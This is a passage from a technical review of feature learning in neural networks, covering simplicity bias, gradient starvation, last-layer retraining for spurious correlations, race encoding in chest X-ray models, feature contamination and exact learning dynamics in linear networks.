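At first, the strong feature has little effect on the weak one. But it soon brings $q$ close to zero, which weakens the push on both weights because $q$ multiplies both. After 100 units of time, the weak feature contributes about a ninth of what it would have alone. If the two features later disagree, the network always follows the strong one, because its contribution is 16 times as large.

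In a deep network, $q$ also multiplies the gradients in all earlier layers. Hidden units that could have learned to compute a harder feature therefore lose most of the gradient that would train them to do so.

A few exceptions can change the outcome. Suppose the strong feature has the wrong sign in 1% of the examples, while the weak one always has the right sign. Ordinary examples push the strong feature's weight up, and the exceptions push it down. These pushes cancel once $q$ has fallen to about 1% on the ordinary examples, because it is then close to 100% on the exceptions. The weak feature's weight keeps growing after that, because both kinds of example push it up.

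*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for why some networks eventually abandon a shortcut. Once the shortcut fits most examples, the exceptions supply a larger share of the gradient, which can be enough for a capable model to learn the harder rule. Across runs, some networks generalised quickly, some slowly and some not at all.

### Simplicity bias at its most extreme

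Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data to test how strongly networks prefer simple features. One simple feature was positive for one label and negative for the other. The complex features, called slabs, were divided into five or seven intervals that alternated between the two labels, so a network needed several thresholds to predict the label from a slab. Each feature predicted the label perfectly.

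The trained networks relied entirely on the simple feature. One test used 249 complex features and one simple one. Randomising all the complex features didn't affect how well the network ranked examples of one label above the other, but randomising the simple feature reduced the ranking to chance. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the training data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

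The complex features are at a disadvantage from the first step of training. For example, a slab feature might be 0 for one label and equally often −1 or 1 for the other. Examples at −1 and 1 push its weight in opposite directions and roughly cancel, whereas every example pushes the simple feature's weight in the same direction. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) similarly describes the simple feature's gradients as building up while the complex feature's gradients fluctuate.

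Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data of this kind, relies on the simple feature. The weights on the slab feature stay close to their small starting values but don't shrink to zero, so the hidden layer may still carry the slab feature even though the output hardly depends on it.

The bias persisted when the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels and the complex ones could predict all of them. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature. On the training data, the networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than they could have scored using the simple feature alone. They must have fitted the exceptions in a way that didn't carry over to new data, presumably by memorising them.

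Exceptions therefore keep the gradient from vanishing, but the network may not learn the harder feature from it. A large dataset also does not guarantee the switch that Marty and colleagues predict. Shah and colleagues' training set was large enough for the same networks to learn the complex features perfectly when they had no simpler alternative.

### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half. Images in one class always pair a 0 with a car, and images in the other always pair a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough, in principle, to identify the class. GoogLeNet, an image network, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

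When GoogLeNet and three other networks were trained on the combined images, they used only the digits. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their outputs, while replacing the digits made their predictions random. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports a replication with the same result, in which accuracy was 99.85% with random photographs and 48.05% with random digits.

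Shah and colleagues examined only the networks' outputs, so their experiments show which half the networks use but not whether the hidden layers encode the difference between cars and trucks.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also examined the hidden layers. They trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on several versions of the data. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network's accuracy was 0% on images whose halves disagreed, as expected if it used only the digit.

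Kirichenko and colleagues also tried blacking out the digit. This test is flawed because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that uses only the top half of the image may classify a black square as a 1. They therefore trained a linear probe on the last convolutional layer, using images in which the digits and photographs varied independently.

When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the probe could tell cars from trucks almost as accurately as a network trained only on the photographs. Random weights could hardly match that, so these networks had learned about the photographs, the harder half of the images. When the digit always matched the label, the probe did well only on easier versions of the task, in which the bottom half showed a piece of clothing or a second digit. The difference between 99% and 100% fits gradient starvation, since only a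 perfect correlation leaves no exceptions from which the network could learn to use the photograph.

In his doctoral thesis, Yunis trained a small fully connected network on the perfectly correlated version. After ordinary training, swapping the digits made almost every prediction wrong, and swapping the photographs changed nothing. He then retrained the network repeatedly from new random weights. In each round, he identified the three most important input directions of every weight matrix and kept later networks from using them. This blocked more and more of the information about the digit. After many rounds, the networks relied on the photographs so much that swapping them made over 70% of the predictions wrong.

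To test whether the photographs had been encoded earlier without affecting the output, Yunis trained a linear probe on the combined middle layers of five networks. The probe distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds. The 4.2-point difference is only slightly larger than the 3.9-point uncertainty in the late score. Yunis warns that both scores are probably too high because the probe was almost as large as the network.

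Without an untrained network for comparison, 65% accuracy doesn't show that ordinary training taught the network anything about cars and trucks. Yunis's method shows that a network can learn the harder half when training blocks the easier one, but it doesn't show that the network learns the harder half without that block.

### Why an easy feature can dominate a representation

An easy feature can also take up most of a representation when the network must also learn a hard one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave a network separate outputs for two independent features, so that neither could substitute for the other. The easy feature was the value of one of 32 input bits, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd.

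The network learned both features, but the easy one accounted for most of the variance in the last hidden layer. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was improving at the hard one.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, as with the counting and difference networks. The activations then vary with intermediate results, such as whether two particular bits are both on, as well as with the final answer. The gap disappeared when they both trained the network on the hard feature first and counted all the variance that the four relevant bits could explain.

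Each feature determined one output, so the network used both. The share of variance that a feature explains is therefore a poor measure of how much the network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues also report in *Representation biases* that even the hidden units carrying information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature that affects it most could conclude that the network barely represents the hard feature, although its output for that feature is always correct.

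### Useful features with too little weight

Kirichenko and colleagues' main experiments separate what a network has learned from how its last layer uses it. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and 95% of the training images have the matching background. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies worst.

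They trained ResNet-50 on three versions of the data and tested it on new images with either a natural or a plain grey background:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Training on a stronger correlation between bird and background made the network much more likely to misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds, but barely affected its ability to recognise birds shown without a background. Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background could recognise birds shown this way almost as well as the others.

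This network used both the bird and the background, but gave the background enough weight to override the bird in many images. If it had ignored the bird, its accuracy on the mismatched groups would have been close to zero, as with the digits and photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

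ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so much of its ability to recognise them may predate the Waterbirds training. The result may show only that further training preserved this ability. The experiments with stacked digits are better evidence that a network learns a harder feature alongside an easier one, because they didn't rely on earlier training.

If a useful feature is present but has too little weight, changing only the last layer should help. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed, discarded the last one, and trained a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to training a linear probe for the label and using it as the network's last layer.

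After the retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9% (the starting figure comes from a separate set of runs). Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the worst-performing groups throughout training, reached 91.4%. The retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, because that average reflects the training data, where the background usually predicts the label.

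The method also worked when the misleading attribute was a person's gender. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, about 15% of people have blond hair, and roughly 14 out of 15 of those are women. A network trained to recognise blond hair scored 46.9% on the group it classified worst, and retraining the last layer raised this to 88.3%. Retraining didn't change the earlier layers, so it can't have removed information about gender from them. The same representation can therefore support a classifier that depends heavily on gender or one that depends on it much less.

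The improvement was smaller in two text tasks. In MultiNLI, the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "no" and "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. In CivilComments, the network classifies online comments as toxic or not, and worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem with misleading correlations lies in the last layer's weights, not in the features the network has learned. Their test of texture and shape supports this only in part. ImageNet classifiers tend to follow an object's texture when it conflicts with its shape. A standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of these cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The earlier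 layers must therefore contribute much of the preference for texture, perhaps because they encode shape less clearly or in a form that one linear layer can't use.

An attribute can also affect a network's output even though the training data gave the network no reason to use it. Ravichander and colleagues' sentence-judging networks encoded tense but were trained only on past-tense sentences, so training could not correct any effect of tense on the output. Suppose a hidden unit responds to the present tense and has a random weight in the last layer. If no training sentence activates the unit, the training sentences contribute nothing to the weight's gradient, and the weight stays random unless something else changes it. The unit could then affect the output when someone tests the network on present-tense sentences.

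### Race in chest X-ray models

Some medical networks have used attributes unrelated to disease. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Such a token can help a network fit the training data if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another.

Networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also encode the patient's race. Whether they use it is harder to determine, because race is not an object that anyone can point to in the image. Ben Glocker and colleagues examined this question in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). One common test freezes a disease network and trains a new last layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues concluded that success on this test is not enough to show that the network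 uses race to detect disease. The new layer has its own weights, which may pick out directions to which the original last layer gives no weight.

Glocker and colleagues also compared error rates between racial groups. The networks' true and false positive rates differed between the groups, but the gap shrank when the researchers resampled the test data to correct for differences in the groups' make-up and in how common disease was. Part of the gap therefore came from the choice of test patients.

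An invented example shows how this can happen. A network detects a disease in 90% of older patients who have it and 70% of younger ones, regardless of race. If 80% of the patients with the disease in one racial group are older, the network detects

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.7=86\%$$

of the cases in that group. If only 40% are older in another group, it detects 78%. The gap of 8 points disappears when both groups have the same mix of ages, so it is not evidence that the network treats patients differently by race. A gap that remains after resampling isn't proof either, because the groups may still differ in ways that the records don't capture, such as how advanced the disease is.

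A more direct test measures how the last layer uses the representation. Let $\delta$ be the average difference between the representations of two racial groups, calculated from patients with the same disease status and similar ages, and let $c$ be the last layer's weights for the disease. Moving a patient's representation by $\delta$ changes the disease score by $c\cdot\delta$. Suppose $\delta=(3,0)$, so that race is easy to read from the first of two units. If $c=(0,2)$, the shift doesn't change the score. If $c=(0.1,2)$, it adds 0.3, which would raise a predicted probability of disease from 50% to 57%. A probe for race would be equally accurate in both cases.

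This test may not isolate race, because the difference $\delta$ could include other traits that vary between the groups, such as body size or the type of X-ray machine. A result of zero also wouldn't rule out that earlier layers had used race to compute the features the last layer relies on. BERT's earlier layers may likewise have used the phrase boundaries that its final layer hardly needed.

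## Attributes with no correlation to the label

Gradient descent can increase a network's weights on a feature that carries no information about the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved this for a small ReLU network in *Feature Contamination*, the paper that named the effect. They wanted to explain why image classifiers fail when the style or setting of the images changes. Feature contamination does not require the spurious correlations, such as the grass behind the cows, that most explanations of this failure rely on. Proofs such as the one in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) also rely on spurious correlation.

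This seems to conflict with Paccolat and colleagues' stripe model, in which rich training made a ReLU network far less sensitive to irrelevant coordinates than to the relevant one. The average value of the irrelevant features explains the difference.

### The data and the network

Each input is a sum of features. A feature is a fixed direction $m_j$ in the input space, and all the directions are at right angles to each other. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature has a strength $z_j$, which is an independent random number between 0 and 1:

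$$x=\sum_{j\in\text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j+\sum_{j\in\text{background}} z_j\,m_j$$

The label sets the sign of the core features, so they predict it perfectly. The background features have the same distribution in both classes, so they don't help predict it. In photographs of animals, the core features might be parts of the animal and the background features the amount of foliage. Zhang and colleagues model a change of setting by drawing the background strengths from the range −1 to 0 at test time and keeping the core features unchanged.

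The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x)$$

Each output weight $a_k$ is set randomly to $1/m$ or $-1/m$ and stays fixed, while the hidden weights $w_k$ start at small random values and are trained. Training minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,h(x))$, which reaches zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Weight decay also shrinks the hidden weights slightly at each step. Every step uses a large batch of new examples, so the effect can't come from memorising a limited training set.

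### Why the pushes stop cancelling

An example changes a unit's weights only if the unit fires for it, meaning that $w_k\cdot x$ is above zero. If the unit fires and the example still has some loss, gradient descent adds a small multiple of $a_k\,y\,x$ to $w_k$.

For a unit with a positive output weight, examples with $y=1$ increase its input weight along a background direction, and examples with $y=-1$ decrease it. Along a core direction, $y$ appears both as the label and in the input, so both classes increase the weight. As the core weights grow, the unit responds more to one class and less to the other.

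In Theorem 4.1, Zhang and colleagues prove that after enough steps, a constant fraction of the units fire for nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. A toy experiment in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) illustrates the same process. Each of the 50 hidden units started with small weights and either aligned with the examples of a single class or stopped firing.

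Suppose the classes are balanced, a background feature has a mean of 0.5 in both, and the unit fires for 95% of the first class and 5% of the second. With many features, no single one has much effect on whether the unit fires, so we can multiply the averages. Examples from the first class increase the background weight by $0.5\times0.95\times0.5=0.2375$, and examples from the second decrease it by $0.5\times0.05\times0.5=0.0125$. The table compares these changes with those for a core feature of the same average strength and with those in linear units, which respond to every example. All values omit a common factor of $1/m$.

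| Unit and feature | Push from the unit's own class | Push from the other class | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit that fires for half of each class, background feature | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| ReLU unit that fires for 95% and 5%, background feature | 0.2375 | −0.0125 | 0.225 |
| ReLU unit that fires for 95% and 5%, core feature | 0.2375 | 0.0125 | 0.25 |
| Linear unit, background feature | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
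| Linear unit, core feature | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Once the unit fires mainly for one class, its background weight grows 90% as fast as its core weight. Units with negative output weights fire mainly for the class $y=-1$. For these units, $a_k$ and $y$ are both negative, so their background weights also grow in the positive direction.

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that, in a constant fraction of the ReLU units, the sum of the core weights, each multiplied by its feature's mean, grows to order 1 with the sign of the unit's class. The same sum over the background weights reaches about the same size, apart from a logarithmic factor. They prove in Theorem 4.4 that if the units are linear instead, every background weight stays about as small as it was at the start.

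Both theorems hold only under certain conditions. The weight decay must be slightly too weak to stop the growth. The linear result needs balanced classes, because if 60% of the examples are in one class, the opposing pushes are 0.3 and 0.2 at the start of training and don't cancel. The background features also can't greatly outnumber the core features. Their growing weights raise a unit's response to both classes, so with too many of them the unit would start firing for both, and the pushes would begin to cancel again.

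### How background features affect the output

A network with two hidden units, one core feature and one background feature illustrates the consequences. Its output is the first unit's activation minus the second's. The core weights are 1 and −1, and both background weights are 0.9, based on the ratio of the pushes.

For an input with $y=1$ and both strengths at 0.5, the first unit's activation is $0.5+0.45=0.95$. The second unit's weighted sum is $-0.5+0.45=-0.05$, so it doesn't fire, and the output is 0.95. Without the background weights, the output would be 0.5. For $y=-1$, the output is −0.95 instead of −0.5. So the background feature moves the output in the right direction for both classes, even though it carries no information about the class. Gradient descent increases the background weights because they cut the hinge loss from 0.5 to 0.05. Larger core weights would have done the same,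 but gradient descent increases both sets of weights at once.

When the background strength changes to −0.5, the first unit's activation falls to $0.5-0.45=0.05$. At −0.6, neither unit fires, and the network can't distinguish the classes even though the core feature is still present. In Theorem 4.3, Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained network has almost no loss on inputs like those in training but a substantial loss when the background strengths are negative. The theorem doesn't cover the number of mistakes, which can be low even when the loss is high. For example, an output of 0.05 has the right sign but a loss of 0.95.

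By the definition given at the beginning, the network *uses* the background feature, because changing the feature changes the output. Within the range of strengths in training, such changes mostly affect how confident the prediction is. The predicted label is at risk of changing only when the feature takes values that never occurred in training.

### When the background features average zero

In the worked example, a constant input of 1 would receive a net push of $0.475-0.025=0.45$. The background feature receives half of that because its mean is 0.5. In effect, gradient descent treats the feature as a constant input of 0.5. The calculation doesn't depend on how the feature varies from one input to the next, though that variation is what would make it an attribute worth probing for.

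If the feature's mean is zero, the push calculated above is zero too, however unevenly the unit fires. A smaller push remains, because a unit with some weight $w_j$ on the feature is slightly more likely to fire when the feature has the same sign as $w_j$. For a normally distributed feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the net push works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,w_j\,(p_+-p_-)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ measure how densely the unit's weighted sums cluster around zero, the firing threshold, in its own class and in the other. This push is proportional to the weight that is already there, which starts out tiny and is as likely to be negative as positive. It disappears when the two densities are equal, as they are for a unit with normally distributed weighted sums that fires for 95% of one class and 5% of the other.

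Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case. They assume that every strength lies between 0 and 1, and their proof tracks only the sum of the background weights, each multiplied by its feature's mean. If the means were zero, that sum would be zero whatever the weights were. Paccolat and colleagues' irrelevant coordinates had a mean of zero, which explains why the pushes on them nearly cancelled.

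How often the condition holds depends on the layer. Developers usually subtract the average pixel value from images, so the inputs average zero. But ReLU activations are never negative, so a feature that passes through them to a later layer has a positive average unless the network recentres its activations, as many networks do.

Giving the network a real constant doesn't remove the effect. Zhang and colleagues also simulated networks whose units had trainable bias terms, with four activation functions, a non-linear relationship between the core features and the label, and AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. The background weights grew in every case.

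### Larger weights and decodability

Zhang and colleagues use "learned feature" to mean a unit's weight vector, not an attribute that has become more decodable. They did not probe their small networks for background features, and the theory gives little reason to expect those features to become more decodable.

Training pushes each background weight in proportion to its feature's mean. If 32 background features have the same mean, their weights grow together, and the unit comes to respond to the sum of the features. If the features also vary equally, a probe that could read only this sum would explain only 1/32, or about 3%, of the variance in any one of them. Anything more has to come from the small random initial weights, which differ from feature to feature.

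Even the sum can't be read separately from the core features. In the two-unit network, a probe has access only to the core strength plus 0.9 times the background strength, so it can't distinguish a high response caused by the core from one caused by the background. Contamination therefore tends to produce a feature that affects the output but is hard to read, the reverse of the phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer.

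Useful features can merge in the same way. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data in which each class consists of several clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. They proved that the weights of each ReLU unit approach an average of the cluster centres, much as contaminated weights grow along the average of the background features. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, units specialise in one cluster.

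The activation function explains the difference. Yang and colleagues' cubic units widen any initial gap between two responses, but a ReLU unit has a slope of 1 whenever it fires. Responses that start at 0.02 and 0.01 therefore grow by the same amount, perhaps to 1.02 and 1.01, and their ratio approaches 1. As a result, ReLU units can fail to separate finer classes that cubic units would separate.

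Averaging also makes the network easier to fool. With $k$ clusters, the change to an input needed to fool it is about $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than for the most robust network, because changing the input along a single direction lowers the response to many clusters at once. Li and colleagues proved that training with the individual clusters as labels avoids this, because the units then learn the clusters separately.

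### Simulations and image networks

Zhang and colleagues' main simulations used 32 core and 32 background features in a 256-dimensional input space, and a network with 256 hidden units. The background weights grew in the ReLU network but not in the linear one. The theorems require the number of input dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of features, which is about 4,000 here. The simulations had only 256 dimensions, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on that condition. The result was the same when the network had to output the strengths of the core features instead of a class.

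The evidence from image networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that units in trained networks responded strongly to a few classes and weakly to most others, as the first step of the theory predicts. But the later layers of ResNet-50, and every layer of a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model), already showed this pattern with random weights. One would also expect class-selective units in any working classifier, so finding them doesn't show that weights on irrelevant features have grown.

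In a more specific test, Zhang and colleagues added red borders to the CIFAR-10 training images, shrank the bordered images back to the original size, and trained a ResNet-32 on them. They then generated pictures of the patterns that units near the end of the network respond to. The colours clearly differed from those in pictures from a network trained on the original images, and they concluded that the network had learned the red even though it was uncorrelated with the labels.

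This evidence is only visual. It includes no probe for the border, no comparison with random weights, and no measurement of how changing the border affected accuracy. The pictures also came from networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its input and may itself alter the features. The description suggests that every training image had the same border. If so, the red was constant, which would fit the theory that a background feature grows because of its average, but would leave no attribute for a probe to predict. A better test would vary the amount of red at random, probe for it before and after training, and then change its average.

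### Copying CLIP

The experiments that led Zhang and colleagues to their theory used CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions to match one with the other. CLIP handles changes in style unusually well. Zhang and colleagues used its image encoder as a teacher and trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the teacher's representations of the ImageNet training photographs. They then trained linear classifiers on each network's representations and tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on five shifted test sets, which include sketches and artworks.

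| Architecture | CLIP, ImageNet | Copy, ImageNet | CLIP, shifted sets | Copy, shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.37% | 69.85% | 39.42% | 31.63% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.33% | 72.28% | 45.27% | 35.18% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.18% | 76.25% | 51.45% | 41.40% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.24% | 79.65% | 60.61% | 48.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.40% | 73.58% | 57.59% | 37.14% |

The four ResNet copies were almost as accurate as CLIP on ordinary photographs but 8 to 12 points less accurate on the shifted sets. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because any that affected CLIP's representations should affect CLIP and its copies similarly. They also reject the objective as an explanation, because the copies had good representations to imitate.

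The other results are harder to interpret because the copies were already worse than their teachers before any shift. The copy of the vision transformer (ViT-B/16) was 6 points behind on ordinary photographs. In separate experiments, copies trained on smaller datasets were 9 points behind on DomainNet, a set of images in several styles, and 17 points behind on wildlife photographs.

For the ResNets, the gap depended heavily on the kind of shift. The ResNet-50 copy was only 1 point behind CLIP on newly collected ordinary photographs, but 11 points behind on sketches and 13 on a set of artworks and other renditions. Contamination could cause this if the copy's units combine the shape of an object with the texture of a photograph. When Zhang and colleagues changed the style of images but kept the objects in place, heatmaps did show the objects contributing less to the copy's predictions.

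A simpler explanation is that CLIP was trained on many drawings and the copy on almost none. Matching CLIP on photographs doesn't determine how the copy represents sketches. Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation because Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues had earlier removed images resembling the test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP remained robust.

The same group has since weakened that argument. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left after that removal, or about 12 million, were still sketches, paintings or other renditions. When the group trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did markedly worse on renditions. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from training on those styles. The copying experiments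 therefore fit the theory of feature contamination but provide little independent support for it.

### Does varied training separate irrelevant features?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on sufficiently diverse data keeps uncorrelated features but *linearises* them, so that each occupies its own direction in the representation and no longer interferes with the features needed for the task.

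The two-unit example shows why encoding an irrelevant feature could help. If one unit carries the core strength plus 0.9 times the background strength, and another carries only the background strength, a linear last layer can subtract 0.9 times the second from the first and recover the core feature exactly. The irrelevant background feature is then fully decodable and also easy to ignore. On this view, a robust network might encode more irrelevant attributes than a fragile one.

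One test used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A ResNet-50 trained on everything except the sketches classified 76.5% of the sketches correctly. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's representations of the same three styles scored 85.7% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 91.6% with its vision transformer. A linear probe for an image's style had an error rate of 1.02% on the first ResNet-50, 0.19% on CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.06% on CLIP's vision transformer.

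The more robust networks did encode style slightly better. But a linear probe was almost 99% accurate on the ordinary network too, so pre-training was hardly needed to separate style from other features. Zhang and colleagues also point to a two-dimensional plot in which the styles overlap for the ordinary network and separate for CLIP. That could just mean that style accounts for more of the variance in CLIP, like the easy features that dominated Lampinen and colleagues' networks. Captions also sometimes mention that an image is a sketch or a cartoon, so style may be relevant to CLIP's own task.

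Later work supports the emphasis on diversity more than the proposed mechanism. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with controlled training sets, CLIP needed to see a variety of styles to generalise to new styles or to new combinations of style and object. Even then, it sometimes failed on the new combinations.

Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues found some evidence against linearisation in several pre-trained representations of the Waterbirds images. Even when they knew exactly which feature to remove, removing the background information was difficult because it was entangled with the rest of the information. This needn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues' success with the same dataset, because their retrained last layer only had to give the background less weight.

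### Memorisation and drift

Irrelevant features can also affect a network without contamination. *How Spurious Features are Memorized*, by Bombari and Mondelli, analyses features that are uncorrelated with the task in models whose hidden features stay fixed or almost fixed. In their account, the effect depends on how much a single training example changes the model and how similar the irrelevant pattern alone looks to the whole example. A model that has memorised one photograph of a dog in front of an unusual wall might answer "dog" when shown only the wall. Their explanation concerns individual training examples, whereas contamination occurs even if no example appears twice.

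*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) describes how the task-irrelevant part of the input can change a network's representations even after the network has learned to ignore it. If training continues once the network has mastered its task, examples that contain both relevant and irrelevant parts keep disturbing the weights, which slowly rotates the representation of the relevant part without changing performance. The drift is faster when the irrelevant part varies more or has more dimensions, and it occurred in a supervised two-layer network as well as in several unsupervised ones. A probe trained at one point could therefore fail later, even though a new probe would decode the attribute as well as before.

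## When in training an attribute appears

A probe on a finished network can't show when an attribute became decodable. That timing can help identify the attribute's source, because leftover information is present before training starts, whereas a network takes time to learn anything new. For one simple kind of network, we can calculate exactly how long that learning takes.

### An exact timetable for linear networks

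Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a linear network with two layers of weights, whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Singular value decomposition splits the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate *directions*. Each direction pairs a weighted sum of the inputs with a weighted sum of the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two vary together.

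Let $a$ be the strength that the network has given to a direction so far. It is the product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out. If the two weights start equal and the directions don't interfere with each other, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The factor $a$ appears because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. While both are tiny, growth is slow. It then speeds up, and slows again as $a$ approaches $s$, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from $a_0$, the direction is half learned after

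$$t_{\text{half}}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With $a_0=0.001$, this takes about $1.04\tau$ for a direction of strength 4 and $3.45\tau$ for one of strength 1. The table shows how much of each direction the network has learned over time, alongside the same values for a network with one layer of weights that start at zero.

| Time | Strength 4, two layers | Strength 1, two layers | Either strength, one layer |
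|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\tau$ | 1.3% | 0.3% | 39% |
| $1\tau$ | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| $2\tau$ | over 99.9% | 5% | 86% |
| $3\tau$ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| $4\tau$ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| $5\tau$ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With one layer, the network learns both directions on the same schedule. The second layer is what makes the weak direction wait.

A direction unrelated to the target has strength zero and never grows. It also barely shrinks, taking $500\tau$ to halve from 0.001. All the directions started at the same size, but by the end of training the strength-4 direction contributes 4,000 times as much variance to the hidden layer as the unrelated one. As with the compressed coordinates in the stripe model, a probe with limited data may read the unrelated direction less well than before, even though it has barely changed.

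The exact solution requires specially chosen starting weights. When Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random weights, the curves were similar but somewhat delayed, because the directions competed. A network with smooth non-linear units also followed the curves closely on the same data, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. Yunis reports that the leading singular vectors of the weight matrices in practical networks become stable earlier in training, which hints at the same order.

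### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used the same equations to explain why networks, like children, tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. A version of their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives one item at a time and is trained to output its properties. All four can grow, the two animals can move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

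This dataset has four directions. The one shared by all the items has strength $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, the one separating animals from plants has strength $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, and the two separating canary from salmon and oak from rose each have strength 1. With $a_0=0.001$ again, the half-way times for these three strengths are $1.49\tau$, $2.15\tau$ and $3.45\tau$ respectively. The network learns to separate animals from plants before it learns the finer distinctions because more items and more properties vary along that direction. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for larger datasets in which properties pass down a branching family tree.

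The example also shows when attributes outside the targets become detectable. Suppose someone probes the hidden layer for whether an item has a heart and whether it has gills, neither of which is a target. If the activations are slightly noisy, a probe can identify the items with hearts once the animal–plant direction has grown. Identifying the one item with gills also requires the canary–salmon direction, which grows later. Neither attribute has a strength of its own, so each becomes detectable only after the directions needed to compute it have grown.

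The network's outputs can go wrong along the way. If $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the learned fractions of the common, animal–plant and canary–salmon directions, the network's answer to whether a salmon can fly is

$$\tfrac14 f_1+\tfrac14 f_2-\tfrac12 f_3$$

The correct output is 0, but the first two terms grow before the third. The output rises to about 0.38 at $2.6\tau$ and falls back to 0.02 by $5\tau$. At the peak, the network has learned that a salmon is an animal but barely distinguishes it from a canary, and half of the animals in its training data can fly. Saxe and colleagues proved that networks with one layer of weights never make this kind of temporary error.

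The network's prediction that salmon fly appears and then fades, but all four directions in the hidden layer only grow. The animal–plant direction's share of the variance between items falls from 86% at $2\tau$ to 46% at the end, as the finer distinctions come to account for more of it. An analysis based on variance could therefore suggest that a network is losing a distinction when it is only learning others. In Lampinen and colleagues' non-linear networks, by contrast, features learned early kept an advantage in variance.

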